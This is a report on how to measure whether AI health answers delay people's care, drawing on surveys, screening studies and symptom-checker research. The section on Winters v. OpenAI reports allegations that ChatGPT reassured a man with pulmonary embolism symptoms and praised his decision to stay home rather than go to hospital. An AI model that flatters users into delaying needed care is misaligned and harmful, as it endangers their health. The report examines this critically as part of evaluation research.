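# Measuring false reassurance from AI health answers through downstream care-seeking behavior

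## What false reassurance is and how it could delay care

False reassurance happens when an answer or a test result leads a person who needs medical care to seek it later than they otherwise would have, or not at all. It has long been a concern in cancer screening, where a clear result might lead people to dismiss later symptoms. The concern now extends to AI chatbots because many people describe their symptoms to one before deciding whether to see a clinician.

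In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a 58-year-old man feels tightness in his chest while carrying shopping upstairs on a Sunday evening. It fades after ten minutes. He describes it to a chatbot and reads in reply that the most likely cause is a strained muscle, and that he should rest and see a doctor if the feeling is still there in a few days. So he waits. On Tuesday the tightness returns while he is sitting still. He calls an ambulance, and hospital doctors find that he is having a heart attack.

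The answer was bad, but whether it delayed his care depends on what he would have done that Sunday without a chatbot, which nobody observed. He might have called an emergency line, or he might just as easily have gone to bed and hoped for the best.

### Triage levels

A triage level is a judgment of where and how urgently a person should seek care. A simple scale has four steps: self-care at home, a routine appointment, care within 24 to 48 hours, and the emergency department. To grade a chatbot's advice on such a scale, evaluators need a reference judgment, for example from doctors who have read the same case. For the man on the stairs, the reference would probably be the emergency department that evening, since new chest tightness on exertion can be an early sign of a blocked heart artery.

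Under-triage is advice to seek less urgent care than the reference judgment calls for, such as "rest for a few days." Over-triage is advice to seek more urgent care than the reference calls for, such as sending someone with an ordinary cold to the emergency department. Both terms describe the advice, not what the person did with it, so an evaluator can count cases of under-triage without learning whether any user stayed home. Accuracy grading means scoring answers against a reference in this way, without observing any user.

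### From the answer to the outcome

An answer can affect a person's health only by changing, in turn, what they understand, what they intend to do, what they actually do, and how long they take to reach care. Any of these steps can fail to lead to the next, which sometimes protects the person from a bad answer.

At the first link, the answer can be wrong for the case as the man described it. It can also be reasonable given what he typed but still miss his actual condition, because he forgot to mention that his left arm ached. Next, he has to understand the answer. Suppose the reply had ended with advice to call an ambulance if the tightness came back at rest. Doctors call this safety-netting, which means telling a person which changes should make them seek care, and how soon. If he stops reading at "strained muscle", he misses that advice.

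He may also understand the answer but not believe it. In *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, Raynes and Maese report on a large US survey from late 2025. Only 4% of people who had recently used AI for health information strongly trusted its accuracy, while about a third distrusted it. Some of those people will go to the hospital even after reading advice to "rest for a few days."

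Care-seeking intention is what a person says they will do about a symptom, and care-seeking behavior is what they then do and when. The two often differ. The man may intend to call the clinic on Monday but get caught up at work, or his wife, who never read the answer, may take him to get care sooner.

The next link is the patient interval, the time from noticing a symptom to first presenting it to a health professional. His ran from Sunday evening to Tuesday. Part of this interval can be unrelated to advice, since a person who tries to book at once but can't get an appointment for nine days also has a long one. The last link is the effect of the delay on health. A two-day delay may lead to the loss of a good deal of heart muscle in a man with a blocked artery but do no harm to a man with a strained chest muscle. A study that measures only the earlier links has to assume the later ones.

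### False reassurance as a difference

For a group of people, the definition comes down to a subtraction:

P(delay | care needed, answer seen) − P(delay | care needed, no answer)

The effect of the AI's answer on delay is the share of people needing care who delay after seeing it, minus the share of those same people who would have delayed had they not seen it. The second share, the counterfactual, is never zero, because people put off care for many reasons. Without the chatbot, the man could still have searched the web or asked his wife, so the counterfactual includes whatever he would have done with what he learned.

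In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who need care, 300 would delay it without an AI answer and 340 would delay it with one. The difference is 40 people, or 4 percentage points. An evaluator who looked only at people who saw the answer would find 340 delays and might blame the AI for all of them, even though 300 would have happened without it.

The 4 points are a net figure, though. The answer could have held back 90 people who would have gone promptly and sent in 50 who would have waited. By the definition at the start of this section, 90 people were falsely reassured, but the net figure is only 40. It could even be zero or negative for a chatbot that does more good than harm overall, although those 90 people would still have come to care late. The net figure helps us judge whether people are better off with the product than without it, and the gross figure is how many people it held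 back. The gross figure is much harder to measure because each person on a given evening either sees the answer or doesn't, so we can't observe what the same person would have done in the other case.

"Delay" also needs a cut-off. If it means arriving later than the right triage level allows, someone who would have arrived one day late without the AI answer but arrives three days late after reading it counts as delayed in both cases, so the comparison misses the two extra days. Recording how many hours or days people wait avoids this.

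The subtraction compares the same people with themselves, so the second term has to be what AI users would have done otherwise. Substituting people who don't use chatbots would be a mistake, because those who ask an AI about a symptom may be younger, less worried, or without a doctor, and any of these could change how long they wait. Methods for estimating what users would have done come later in the report.

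### What falls outside the definition

A wrong answer that the user ignores is under-triage but not false reassurance. If a chatbot tells a man he has a strained muscle, and he doesn't believe it and drives to the hospital, the answer was inaccurate but did not falsely reassure him. The error is still worth recording because another user might believe it.

The definition also excludes correct reassurance. Someone with a cold who stays home after reading that a cold needs no doctor has skipped a visit because of an AI answer, and is better off for it. Both terms of the subtraction therefore include the condition "care needed". Without that condition, a chatbot that kept healthy people from making unnecessary visits would appear dangerous.

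Delay caused by cost or access is harder to separate from delay caused by false reassurance, because people who can't get to a doctor are often the ones asking a chatbot. In West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), 14% of recent users cite being unable to pay for a visit as a reason for turning to AI, and 16% cite being unable to reach a provider. Raynes and Maese put the share who could not pay at 32% in households earning under $24,000 a year and 2% in those earning $180,000 or more. If a woman with no insurance was never going to see a doctor, a soothing answer didn't change when she got care, so her delay appears in both terms and cancels. But if she was undecided because of the bill, and would have gone sooner without the answer, then she was falsely reassured, even though money was most of the reason she stayed home.

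### How common the situation is

The health policy organization KFF polled 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had turned to an AI chatbot for health information in the past year, and 29% had asked about their physical health. Among those who used AI for health information, 41% said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider, according to KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026). For these people, an AI's answer could change that decision. Among those who had asked about physical health, 42% did not follow up with a doctor or other health professional. KFF's release does not show how many of them needed a doctor or had ever planned to see one, so this figure alone is not cause for alarm.

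The pollster Gallup and West Health, a group of nonprofits, came closer to measuring what people would have done without AI. They asked respondents whether information or advice from AI had led them, at any time in the past 30 days, not to see a provider they "otherwise would have seen." Fourteen percent said yes, which Raynes and Maese project to about 14 million US adults.

The 14% who avoided a healthcare visit because of AI-generated information are a share of people who had used AI for health information in the past 30 days. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* lists 2,407 such respondents, out of 5,660 adults in the whole survey. West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about* shows that 23% of all respondents, and 58% of recent users, had asked AI about physical symptoms in the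 past 30 days, so recent users make up about 40% of adults. Fourteen percent of that 40% is between 5% and 6% of adults, which fits the 14 million figure. The press release also states that a quarter of adults, over 66 million people, have used AI for health information, and readers who apply the 14% to that group will get about 9 million, which is too few.

So roughly one adult in twenty, not one in seven, reported skipping a visit. It is unclear why a general question yields 25% and a list of topics implies 40%; perhaps people remember more when they see a list. The estimates also depend on what people count as AI. More than half of the recent users in the Gallup survey had used AI tools inside web searches, such as the summaries Google puts above its results, and someone who glanced at one of those might not report using a chatbot.

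The release also gives a figure of 84% for recent users who "still saw a healthcare provider", which would be remarkably high for a single month. This appears to be the share who answered no when asked whether they had skipped a visit, a group that also includes people who weren't considering one.

Gallup asked about providers people would have seen, but nobody checked whether they needed to see them, so the skipped visits can't all be counted as harms. If one in twenty of the 14 million people who skipped a visit had a condition that called for care, that would be 700,000 people; if one in two hundred did, it would be 70,000. The survey is compatible with either figure. Some of the skipped visits were surely unnecessary. In West Health-Gallup's *Outcomes of using AI for healthcare information*, 19% credit an AI tool with helping them avoid an unnecessary test or procedure, and 22% credit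 it with helping them catch a health issue earlier. The 22% can't be compared directly with the 14% who skipped a visit, because the first question covers a lifetime of use and the second covers 30 days.

The respondents also had to judge, from memory, what they would have done without the chatbot. A person can blame the chatbot for a visit they would have put off anyway, or fail to notice that an answer swayed them. The people most harmed by a delay may also be unable to complete a questionnaire. The first error inflates the 14% and the other two lower it, so the true share could be higher or lower.

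### Winters v. OpenAI

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on July 22, 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT's advice discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the lung's arteries by blood clots (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). What follows is his side's account, which no court has tested.

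According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), a man had a dizzy spell at home on June 4, 2025, and a worse one four days later, in the middle of a sermon. He went on leave and spent most of the following weeks in a recliner, consulting ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-4o. Its replies attributed his dizziness to a nervous system disorder and encouraged him to keep resting. When he wrote that people in his church thought he was crazy for not going to the hospital, ChatGPT praised him for "choosing a calm, deliberate, and physiologically sound path to recovery". On July 13, hours after ChatGPT described tenderness in his groin as "not something dangerous", he called 911 with chest pain and shortness of breath, and doctors found massive clots in both lungs.

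If all of that is accurate, the case is about as strong as a single case can be, with written advice, a dated sequence of events and a near-fatal outcome. It still doesn't show what he would have done without ChatGPT, and the complaint contains evidence on both sides. Church members were urging him to go to the hospital and his wife is a registered nurse, so without the chatbot he might well have gone in June. But the emergency staff who examined him after he left the pulpit also reassured him, advising him that he appeared stable. He had spent years feeling that doctors dismissed his symptoms, and he called for help himself when the chest pain came.

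The suit also involves a second kind of harm besides false reassurance. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him to stay in the recliner and that his doctors attributed the embolism to lack of movement. If so, the advice helped cause the illness as well as delaying its treatment. An evaluator would have to count these harms separately, since bad treatment advice can injure even someone who sees a doctor every week. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) notes another case of advice alleged to be dangerous in itself, a wrongful-death suit filed against OpenAI in October 2026 by the family of a Seattle woman with epilepsy who died after tapering off her medication.

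OpenAI responded that ChatGPT "should never be used as a substitute for medical care" and that treating chatbots as the only factor in people's medical decisions is an oversimplification. The second point is a claim about what would have happened without the chatbot, which OpenAI is no better placed to know than Winters is. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* reports this response, along with OpenAI's own count that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT health questions each week. One lawsuit can't establish a rate of harm, because Winters sued after things went badly, while people who read a similar answer and were fine, or who ignored it, have no reason to go to court. The article also mentions a February study in which OpenAI's health tool, ChatGPT Health, often gave poor advice in emergencies, but the study assessed only the tool's answers and involved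 no users.

People also tell stories of AI helping them avoid a delay. In TechRadar's *We almost let my dad sleep through a stroke*, a family credits ChatGPT with their decision not to let him sleep, though they can't know what they would have done without it either.

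## Do negative screening results and all-clear diagnoses delay care?

Every screening test misses some cases. A woman with breast cancer can receive a letter reporting a normal mammogram. If she finds a lump six months later, she may remember the letter and put off seeing a doctor. Similarly, a man with blood in his stool may have tests and hear that it isn't cancer. If the bleeding comes back, he may assume it's the same harmless thing.

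Many patients describe delays like these. The few studies with a comparison group have mostly found small effects or none, but almost none of them measured how long people with symptoms waited.

### False negatives in screening

A false negative is a normal result in someone who has the disease. *False-negative results in screening programmes* (Petticrew, Sowden and colleagues, 2000) reviews the consequences of such results for Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The reviewers searched 18 databases and screened 6,660 abstracts, but found only 13 papers with numbers on the medical consequences, seven of them primary studies. Most of the other papers offered only anecdotes.

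The evidence on breast cancer included a retrospective study of 36 women, some of whom had a lump they could feel but whose biopsies were delayed because of a negative mammogram. Cancer had reached the lymph nodes under the arm more often in these women than in those whose biopsies were not delayed. This is a reason to take delay seriously, though the mammograms may have reassured the doctors rather than the women.

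The review also describes a model of how such a delay could affect survival. A tumor that doubles in size every two months measures 1 cm when screening misses it, and the woman can feel it at 2 cm. She lives another three and a half years if she goes to a doctor then, and about a year less if she trusts the negative result and waits. With a slow-growing tumor, the difference would probably go unnoticed. The model assumes that she waits, so it can't be used to estimate how often women do.

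The review also cites a re-examination of cases from a large Canadian breast screening study, which found that screening error may have delayed diagnosis by 1 to 11 months in 35% of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screening result and before the next screening is due. This delay is relative to a mammogram that caught the tumor. Measuring false reassurance requires comparing a negative result with no result, because a woman whose mammogram missed a tumor might have received her diagnosis just as late without screening. Petticrew and colleagues could not tell from the studies they cite whether people with false negatives fared worse than they would have without screening. They concluded that false negatives may delay the detection of breast and cervical cancer, and warned that the lack of consistent findings might only reflect how little research existed.

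Negative results did not seem to discourage women from further screening. In England in the mid-1990s, 75% of women attended after their first invitation to breast screening, and 90% of women who had attended once came back for the next round. However, women who attend once are likely to attend again anyway, and attendance rates don't show whether women ignore lumps they find between rounds.

### Bowel screening

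Bowel screening is a good place to look for false reassurance because the older stool test misses many cancers. It detects hidden blood, and some tumors don't bleed enough. Barnett, Weller and colleagues (2018) report in *The contribution of a negative colorectal screening test result to symptom appraisal* that 30% to 50% of all colorectal cancers in the screened population of the Scottish and English pilot programs were interval cancers.

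Researchers interviewed 26 people with interval colorectal cancers, all within six months of diagnosis, about how they had interpreted their symptoms and whether their negative screening result had played any part. Most had taken the result as an "all clear", but many didn't think of it when their symptoms began because they didn't suspect cancer. They put the symptoms down to hemorrhoids, a stomach bug, age or tiredness, and one woman, whose pain was far from her bowel, thought it was her hip. For these people, the screening result may have had little to do with the delay.

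A smaller group did remember the result, and some of them said it had made them play down their symptoms and wait longer. One woman, worried after her sister's cancer diagnosis, told herself that nothing could be wrong with her because she'd had the tests. Even in this group, Barnett and colleagues found no strong sign that the result was the main or only reason for waiting. People were also caring for a spouse, for example, or about to leave for a family holiday. Some were already reluctant to see a doctor and used the result as an excuse.

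The result letters included safety-netting advice, but one man still felt falsely reassured. He said he had taken comfort from each negative result, then remarked that the letter clearly told people with certain symptoms to see their doctor.

Two years earlier, many of the same researchers had studied people with a recent negative result and no cancer diagnosis. For *Understanding of a negative bowel screening result*, Barnett, Weller and colleagues (2016) ran six focus groups with 35 people in Coventry and Lothian. Some understood the result well. In three groups, people compared it to the annual safety test for British cars, which only shows that the car was sound on the day. Others were surprised to learn that a negative result was no guarantee, and some admitted that they didn't always read the leaflets.

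The participants agreed that reassurance from a negative result could lead to a short delay in seeking care if symptoms developed. Many also said they would see a doctor promptly about blood in their stool, but would watch and wait with vaguer symptoms such as tiredness. They were describing what they would do about imagined symptoms, and they had volunteered to spend an hour or more talking about bowel cancer. They may well seek care sooner than most people, or at least be more inclined to say they would.

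### All-clear diagnoses after a symptom

More than 80% of people whom British doctors refer urgently for suspected cancer turn out not to have it. Renzi, Whitaker and Wardle (2015), in *Over-reassurance and undersupport after a ‘false alarm’*, reviewed what these people do when a symptom returns or a new one appears. They excluded studies of screening because people who went to a doctor with a symptom may react to an all-clear differently from people who were screened. Of 1,442 papers, 19 qualified. Fourteen were purely qualitative, and the median study had 45 participants.

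Patients in 15 of the 19 studies described being reassured. In the largest study, a survey of 3,005 women with breast symptoms, 15.7% of the women said they hadn't seen a doctor about a lump because they had already seen a doctor about it. This was the most common reason given. Some of these women were probably right not to go back, if a doctor had examined the same lump and found it harmless.

Among 242 patients with colorectal cancer, those first diagnosed with something else had a diagnostic delay of 10.2 months, against 2.4 months for the others. This gap can't be read as the effect of reassurance, because diagnostic delay can include time that doctors spent treating the wrong condition. A patient who is misdiagnosed at first will nearly always wait longer for the right diagnosis, even if he goes back as soon as his symptoms return. In a study of head and neck cancer, half of the 155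 patients who had initially received an all-clear waited more than three weeks before returning, and a tenth waited more than four months. This study measured the patients' own delay but had no comparison group, and three weeks may be how long people typically wait with a sore throat.

Renzi and colleagues also found a second reason for delay, which they call undersupport. Some patients didn't return after the first visit because they felt the doctor had dismissed them, feared looking like hypochondriacs, or didn't know what to do if the symptom continued. These patients were often still worried, so a questionnaire that measured only reassurance would miss them, even though their delay also began with an all-clear.

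Most of the studies in the review relied on cancer patients' recollections. To avoid this, Renzi, Whitaker and colleagues (2016), in *Unintended consequences of an ‘all-clear’ diagnosis for potential cancer symptoms*, first surveyed people aged 50 and over at four English general practices. Of the 2,042 who replied, 936 reported at least one of 14 possible warning signs of cancer, such as a lasting cough or a change in bowel habit. The researchers wrote to these people again three months later and then interviewed 62 who still had the symptom. None of the 62 had a previous cancer diagnosis, 90% had received an all-clear in the past two years, and 42% had waited at least three months before seeking help.

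Reassurance and undersupport both came up again as reasons for delay, but in a smaller number of cases an earlier all-clear had encouraged someone to go promptly. An all-clear can therefore delay care or speed it up, and interviews with late-diagnosed patients could easily miss the second effect. By choosing people whose symptoms had lasted three months, the researchers left out anyone who had gone early and been treated successfully. They also used prompts late in the interviews, and one of these encouraged a yes by mentioning that some people wait after earlier tests before asking whether the interviewee had done the same.

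It is reasonable to be somewhat reassured by an all-clear. Renzi and colleagues cite a British study in which 10% of first urgent referrals led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 5% of second ones. A patient with a returning symptom therefore faced half the earlier risk, but 1 in 20 is still far too high to ignore.

A longer delay also doesn't always go with a more advanced cancer. *CA125 test result, test-to-diagnosis interval, and stage in ovarian cancer at diagnosis* looked at women who had a blood test for ovarian cancer before their diagnosis. Although the women with a normal result waited longer for a diagnosis, most of them had early-stage cancer, unlike the women with an abnormal result. The test is probably more likely to miss small or slow tumors, which also do the least damage while a woman waits. An evaluator who looked only at stage might conclude that a falsely normal result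 helped the patient.

### Controlled studies

*Do negative screening test results cause false reassurance?* (Cooper, Harvie and French, 2017) provides the main evidence against false reassurance. Cooper and colleagues looked for trials that compared people who received a negative screening result with people who were not screened, and found nine studies with 55 relevant measures, taken from immediately after screening to 11 years later. The differences were typically small, and few were statistically significant. The researchers concluded that false reassurance "should not be considered a significant harm of screening".

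That conclusion is broader than their evidence. Cooper and colleagues were testing whether a negative result works like a certificate of health, so that a smoker with clear lungs feels free to go on smoking. They therefore collected data on perceived risk of disease, worry, lifestyle habits such as smoking and diet, and self-rated health, but not on how long people waited to see a doctor after noticing a symptom. Someone could rate her cancer risk the same as before screening, keep the same diet, and still wait an extra month with a lump. The studies also had a high risk of bias and often used invalid measures of behavior, so the review is only modest evidence even about the outcomes it covered.

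A 2013 review by Rolfe and Burton came closer to measuring care-seeking behavior. They pooled 14 randomized trials with 3,828 patients who had symptoms but were unlikely to have a serious disease. Doctors tested some of the patients and not others. Petrie and Sherriff summarize the results in *Normal diagnostic test results do not reassure patients*. Testing had no clear effect on worry about illness in the three trials that measured it (odds ratio 0.87, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.39). It also did not affect general anxiety in two trials, or whether symptoms persisted in ten.

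But in the 11 trials that recorded later consultations, tested patients had 23% lower odds of seeing a doctor again than untested patients (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.96). If 40 of every 100 untested patients went back, about 34 of every 100 tested patients would do so (95% confidence interval 29 to 39).

The drop in return visits is important for the study of false reassurance. Petrie and Sherriff treat it as minor next to the lack of reassurance, and it may be minor for a doctor deciding whether a scan is worth the money. But patients went back less often even though the trials detected no reduction in their worry, so a study that measured only feelings would have missed the change in behavior. Because the trials were randomized, the drop is also stronger evidence of a real effect than anything patients say in interviews. It isn't evidence of harm, however, because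 Rolfe and Burton chose trials of patients who were unlikely to be seriously ill, so most of the missing visits were probably unnecessary.

### Why the interviews and the controlled studies disagree

The two groups of researchers disagree less than it seems, and both could be right, because they measured different things. The interviewers asked about delays in seeking care for a symptom, while most of the controlled studies recorded beliefs, moods and habits.

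Interviewing only people who delayed can also exaggerate the effect of a negative result. Suppose 200 people with cancer notice a bowel symptom after a negative bowel screening result, and 60 of them wait more than a month before seeing a doctor. If none of the 200 had been screened, 55 would have waited that long, so the negative result delayed five people. When a researcher interviews the 60, 30 might truthfully say that the result reassured them, but 25 of those 30 would have waited anyway because of a holiday or a fear of hospitals. The researcher can't separate the 5 from the 25 without a matching group of unscreened people.

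Patients who know they have cancer also have a reason to search their memory for what went wrong, and a reassuring letter is easy to blame. Because researchers start from patients with cancer, often to learn why the diagnosis came late, they see the cases where reassurance turned out worst and miss the thousands of people whom the same letter reassured correctly.

Some of the selection works in the opposite direction. A person who ignores a symptom until the next round of screening finds the tumor by definition doesn't have an interval cancer, so a study of interval cancers leaves out some of the longest delays. Interviews also leave out people who are too ill to talk or have died. Interviews with diagnosed patients are still good evidence that false reassurance happens and of how it happens, but they can't give us its rate. We can't even be sure whether they make it look more or less common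 than it is.

### A study that measured the waiting time

In *Breast cancer screening*, de Gelder, van As and colleagues (2008) compared how long screened and unscreened patients waited to see their general practitioner (GP) after noticing symptoms, known as the patient interval. They gave a questionnaire to 155 consecutive breast cancer patients at a clinic in Rotterdam, asking when each had first noticed something wrong and when she had first seen her GP about it. They then compared 32 patients who had taken part in screening and later noticed symptoms with 42 who had no screening history.

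Almost the same share of each group had waited 30 days or more before seeing a GP, 31.2% of the screened group and 31.0% of the unscreened group. After seeing a GP, both groups also reached the breast clinic about equally fast, with medians of 7 and 6 days. De Gelder and colleagues concluded that false reassurance played at most a minor role.

The study measures the right outcome, has a sensible comparison group, and includes only people who needed care, but it is small. The percentages correspond to 10 of 32 patients and 13 of 42, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 21 percentage points fewer long waits among screened patients to about 21 points more. The study could easily have missed an increase of 10 points, which would matter a great deal in a national program. Reliably detecting a rise from 31% to 36% would take about 1,400 patients in each group.

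The groups may also have differed from the start, because women who accept a screening invitation may tend to see a doctor quickly. If so, the screened patients should have sought care faster than the others, and finding no difference could hide a real delay. Two of the 53 patients whose cancers were found by screening had also noticed symptoms beforehand, and they had waited two and a half years and four years. They may have been relying on the next mammogram to check those symptoms, though two patients are too few to say.

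### The NHS-Galleri trial

A much larger study, the NHS-Galleri trial in England, evaluated Galleri, a blood test made by the company GRAIL that looks for traces of DNA from many kinds of cancer. *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis* (Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 142,250 people aged 50 to 77 gave blood and were then split at random into two groups. The researchers tested one group's blood once a year for up to three years and stored the other group's.

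The trial missed its main goal, which was to reduce the number of cancers diagnosed at stage III or IV. But 225 people in the tested group received their diagnosis after an emergency, such as a collapse at home, compared with 286 in the control group, a drop of 21.3%. (Earlier reports gave other figures for this drop: 25% in NHS-Galleri's *Did the test change how people were diagnosed?*, last updated in May, and 20% in The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* (2026).)

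The test also missed most cancers. In *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test*, Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026) report that it detected 937 of the 3,051 cancers diagnosed within 12 months of a blood draw, or 30.7%. The other 2,114 followed a negative test. If negative results led people to ignore their symptoms, we might expect some of those cancers to end in an emergency, and emergencies to rise. Emergencies fell, which might suggest that false reassurance is rare.

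The conclusion doesn't follow, because nobody in the trial received a negative result. The trial was double-blind, and only people who tested positive were told anything. Everyone else gave blood each year without knowing whether the laboratory had tested it or frozen it. Hearing nothing may have reassured some of them, but almost everyone in both groups heard nothing, so any delay this caused would be about equal in both and wouldn't show up when the groups were compared.

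The number of emergencies would have been hard to interpret even if the researchers had sent out negative results, because earlier detection reduces emergencies while delay adds to them. If a test that finds 30.7% of cancers also prevented 30.7% of emergencies, the tested group would have had about 198, but it had 225. False reassurance can't explain the extra 27, because no one in this trial was sent a negative result. The gap must have another cause, perhaps that the cancers that lead to emergencies are harder for the test to find or grow too fast for a yearly test to catch. In an unblinded trial, the same gap could have been mistaken for false reassurance, or a sizable overall drop in emergencies could have masked a real effect of that size.

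In *The National Health Service–Galleri multicancer screening trial*, investigators Sasieni, Swanton and Neal (2025) acknowledge the criticism that the trial can't measure how behavior changes after a negative result, but reply that no trial of an experimental test could. Participants in such a trial are told that the test may or may not work, while people in a routine program are told that the benefits outweigh the harms and that a negative result means low risk, not no risk. That's a fair point, but it doesn't make the measurement useless. People would probably trust an unproven test less than an established one, so if negative results from the unproven test still delayed care, that would be a serious warning about the routine program.

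There is no published data on how NHS-Galleri participants sought help after a negative test. Neal and colleagues say results on psychological outcomes and use of health services will follow, but the blinding will limit what these can show about reassurance. *Experience of NHS diagnostic investigation* reports one set of interviews from the trial, but only with people who had a positive result. If the NHS offers the test routinely, roughly 99 in 100 people screened each year will get a negative result, and nobody knows how they will respond to symptoms afterward.

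### From test results to AI answers

People usually feel well when they receive a screening result. For the result to delay care, they have to develop a symptom months later, remember the result, and connect the two. Many people in the bowel cancer interviews did not complete these steps. An AI answer comes when someone already has a symptom and is deciding what to do about it, so they don't have to remember the answer or work out whether it applies to their symptom. The weak effects in screening studies are therefore poor evidence that AI answers are safe.

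A few of the bowel screening participants were in nearly the same position as a chatbot user. They already had symptoms when they took the test, and for some this was part of the reason for taking it. They were using a screening test to answer a question about a symptom, which it isn't designed to do, and after a negative result they felt the symptom was less serious or less urgent.

All-clear diagnoses are a closer match to chatbot answers because both go to people with a symptom. The trials that Rolfe and Burton pooled are the best guide to what could happen, and they suggest a modest drop in visits with little change in worry. But those patients had already seen a doctor, who could examine them and had judged them unlikely to be seriously ill. Many people who ask a chatbot haven't seen a doctor, so a falsely reassuring answer could lead them to skip a first visit, which is usually worth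 more than a second. However, people tend to believe a doctor who has a scan, whereas few users in the Gallup survey strongly trusted AI health information. We can't tell from the screening literature which of these differences matters more.

Most of this research concerns cancer, where delays usually run to weeks or months. But people also ask chatbots about chest pain, fevers and sudden weakness, and for some of these a delay of a few hours can be fatal. A study that counted only waits of 30 days or more, as the main comparison in Rotterdam did, would miss nearly all of this harm.

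A bowel screening letter arrives every two years with the same wording for everyone, while a chatbot user can ask again an hour later and describe the symptom differently. Asking again could help if the person reports that the pain is getting worse and goes to the hospital because of the new answer, but it could make things worse if they keep asking until they get the answer they hoped for. We can't estimate how often either happens from research on letters.

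Undersupport may also delay care among people who use chatbots. Patients who felt humiliated by a doctor stayed away from doctors, and a chatbot is an obvious alternative for them, as it may have been for Scott Winters, the former pastor suing OpenAI. If such a person reads a reassuring answer and stays home, both the earlier humiliation and the answer contributed to the delay. Studies of online symptom checkers are closer to this situation because people consult them about a current symptom, often before seeing a clinician.

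## Do online symptom checkers delay care?

An online symptom checker is a program that asks a person about their symptoms, then suggests possible causes and a triage level, which is how urgently they should seek care. *Impact of a Symptom Checker App on Patient-Physician Interaction*, by Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues, describes Ada, one of the most widely used. The user enters their age, sex, medical history and symptoms, then answers yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions for about six to eight minutes. Ada compares the answers with a built-in library of diseases and symptoms, using a Bayesian network to estimate how probable each disease is given the answers so far. The user then sees one to five possible causes and a triage level. A chatbot has no fixed questions. The user types whatever seems important, and the language model composes a reply, sometimes without asking anything. The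 man with chest tightness might never have mentioned his aching arm to a chatbot, while a symptom checker would probably have asked about it. He could also have argued with a chatbot until he got a milder answer, which is harder to do with a multiple-choice form.

Most researchers who study symptom checkers have either graded the advice or asked users about their plans.

### Plans before and after

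*Association of Use of Online Symptom Checkers With Patients’ Plans* (Winn, Somai and colleagues, 2019) analyzed 158,083 sessions with Buoy, a free American symptom checker. Before and after each session, users stated what kind of care they planned to seek. The share who were unsure fell from 34% to 21%. Among those who named a level of care both times, 32% switched to a less urgent plan, 65% kept the same one, and 4% switched to a more urgent one.

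Part of that imbalance probably comes from the questionnaire, which offered self-treatment and "watch and wait" as options only after the session. Someone who had always meant to wait had to choose something else beforehand, perhaps primary care. If they chose waiting afterward, this counted as a change to a less urgent plan even though their intention hadn't changed.

The 158,083 sessions were also only 12% of all sessions in the period, because most users didn't answer both questions. Winn and colleagues didn't know whether the advice was right or what users did next. In these data, a person with a cold who dropped plans for a clinic visit would look the same as a person with appendicitis who dropped plans to go to the hospital. The study shows that plans often change around the time of a session, but it provides little evidence about whether care is delayed.

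### Following the advice

Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues (2019) found 27 studies of symptom checkers for their systematic review, *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services*, but hardly any covered what users did afterward. Six studies reported on safety and found no problems, but the reviewers called this evidence weak because most of the studies were short and small and recorded few or no adverse events. Some programs let users request an appointment with their own doctor after answering the questions. Studies of these programs generally collected no data on users who decided against an appointment, even though the programs are unlikely to delay care much for anyone else.

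Only one study in the review checked whether users had followed the advice. Of 192 users of a Dutch website, 35 answered a follow-up survey, and 20 of them said they had followed the advice.

England's NHS 111 online is a far larger service. It is the web version of a telephone line for urgent problems that aren't emergencies, and it asks users a series of questions before recommending what to do. According to NHS England's *111 online flow diagram 2024 25* (2025), people completed 7.8 million sessions that year, with a median length of 82 seconds. Only 8% ended with advice to self-care, while 44% ended with advice to seek primary care and 9% with advice to call an ambulance. This caution limits how often the service can tell a sick person to stay home, though 8% is still almost 600,000 sessions a year. It can also under-triage people by sending them to a GP when they need an ambulance.

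Turner, Knowles and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of NHS 111 Online on the NHS 111 telephone service*, surveyed 3,728 online users and 795 callers to the telephone line. Of the online users, 67.5% said they had followed the advice, while 88% of callers said they had followed it fully. Compliance is a poor measure of safety, however, because patients can follow advice that is wrong, such as being told to rest during a heart attack.

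Of the 1,169 people who ignored the advice, 27% wanted to see whether their symptoms changed, 26% didn't want to waste anyone's time, and 24% said they were unable to follow it, often because they couldn't get to see a GP. If these people needed care, many delayed it despite the advice. *Examining GP online consultation in a primary care setting in east midlands*, a smaller study, found the same pattern, with only 16 of 40 patients advised to seek urgent or emergency care doing so. An evaluator who counted every late arrival after an online session as false reassurance would include people who had been told to seek care but delayed it.

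Within seven days, 31% of the online users had contacted no health service, compared with 16% of callers. The website may have reassured people more than the nurses and call handlers did, but the difference could also be because callers were sicker, which they probably were. Turner and colleagues asked both groups what they would have done without the service. Among those who gave a single answer, 43% of online users said they would have contacted nobody, compared with 5% of callers. Only 4% of online users would have called an ambulance or gone to an emergency department, compared with 46% of callers.

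If those answers are right, few users of NHS 111 online were planning an emergency visit before they used it, and many had no plan to contact anyone until the website advised it. But Turner and colleagues warn that answers to such hypothetical questions may not match behavior. They also estimate that only 0.7% of online contacts before the pandemic led to a completed questionnaire, and people who ended up in intensive care are unlikely to have completed one.

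Medical records avoid this problem. Lewis, Stone and colleagues (2021), in *Patient compliance with NHS 111 advice*, linked 3.6 million calls to the telephone line with emergency department records in one English region. They found that 11% of patients whom a person on the phone had advised to self-care or see primary care went to an emergency department anyway.

### The ESSENCE study

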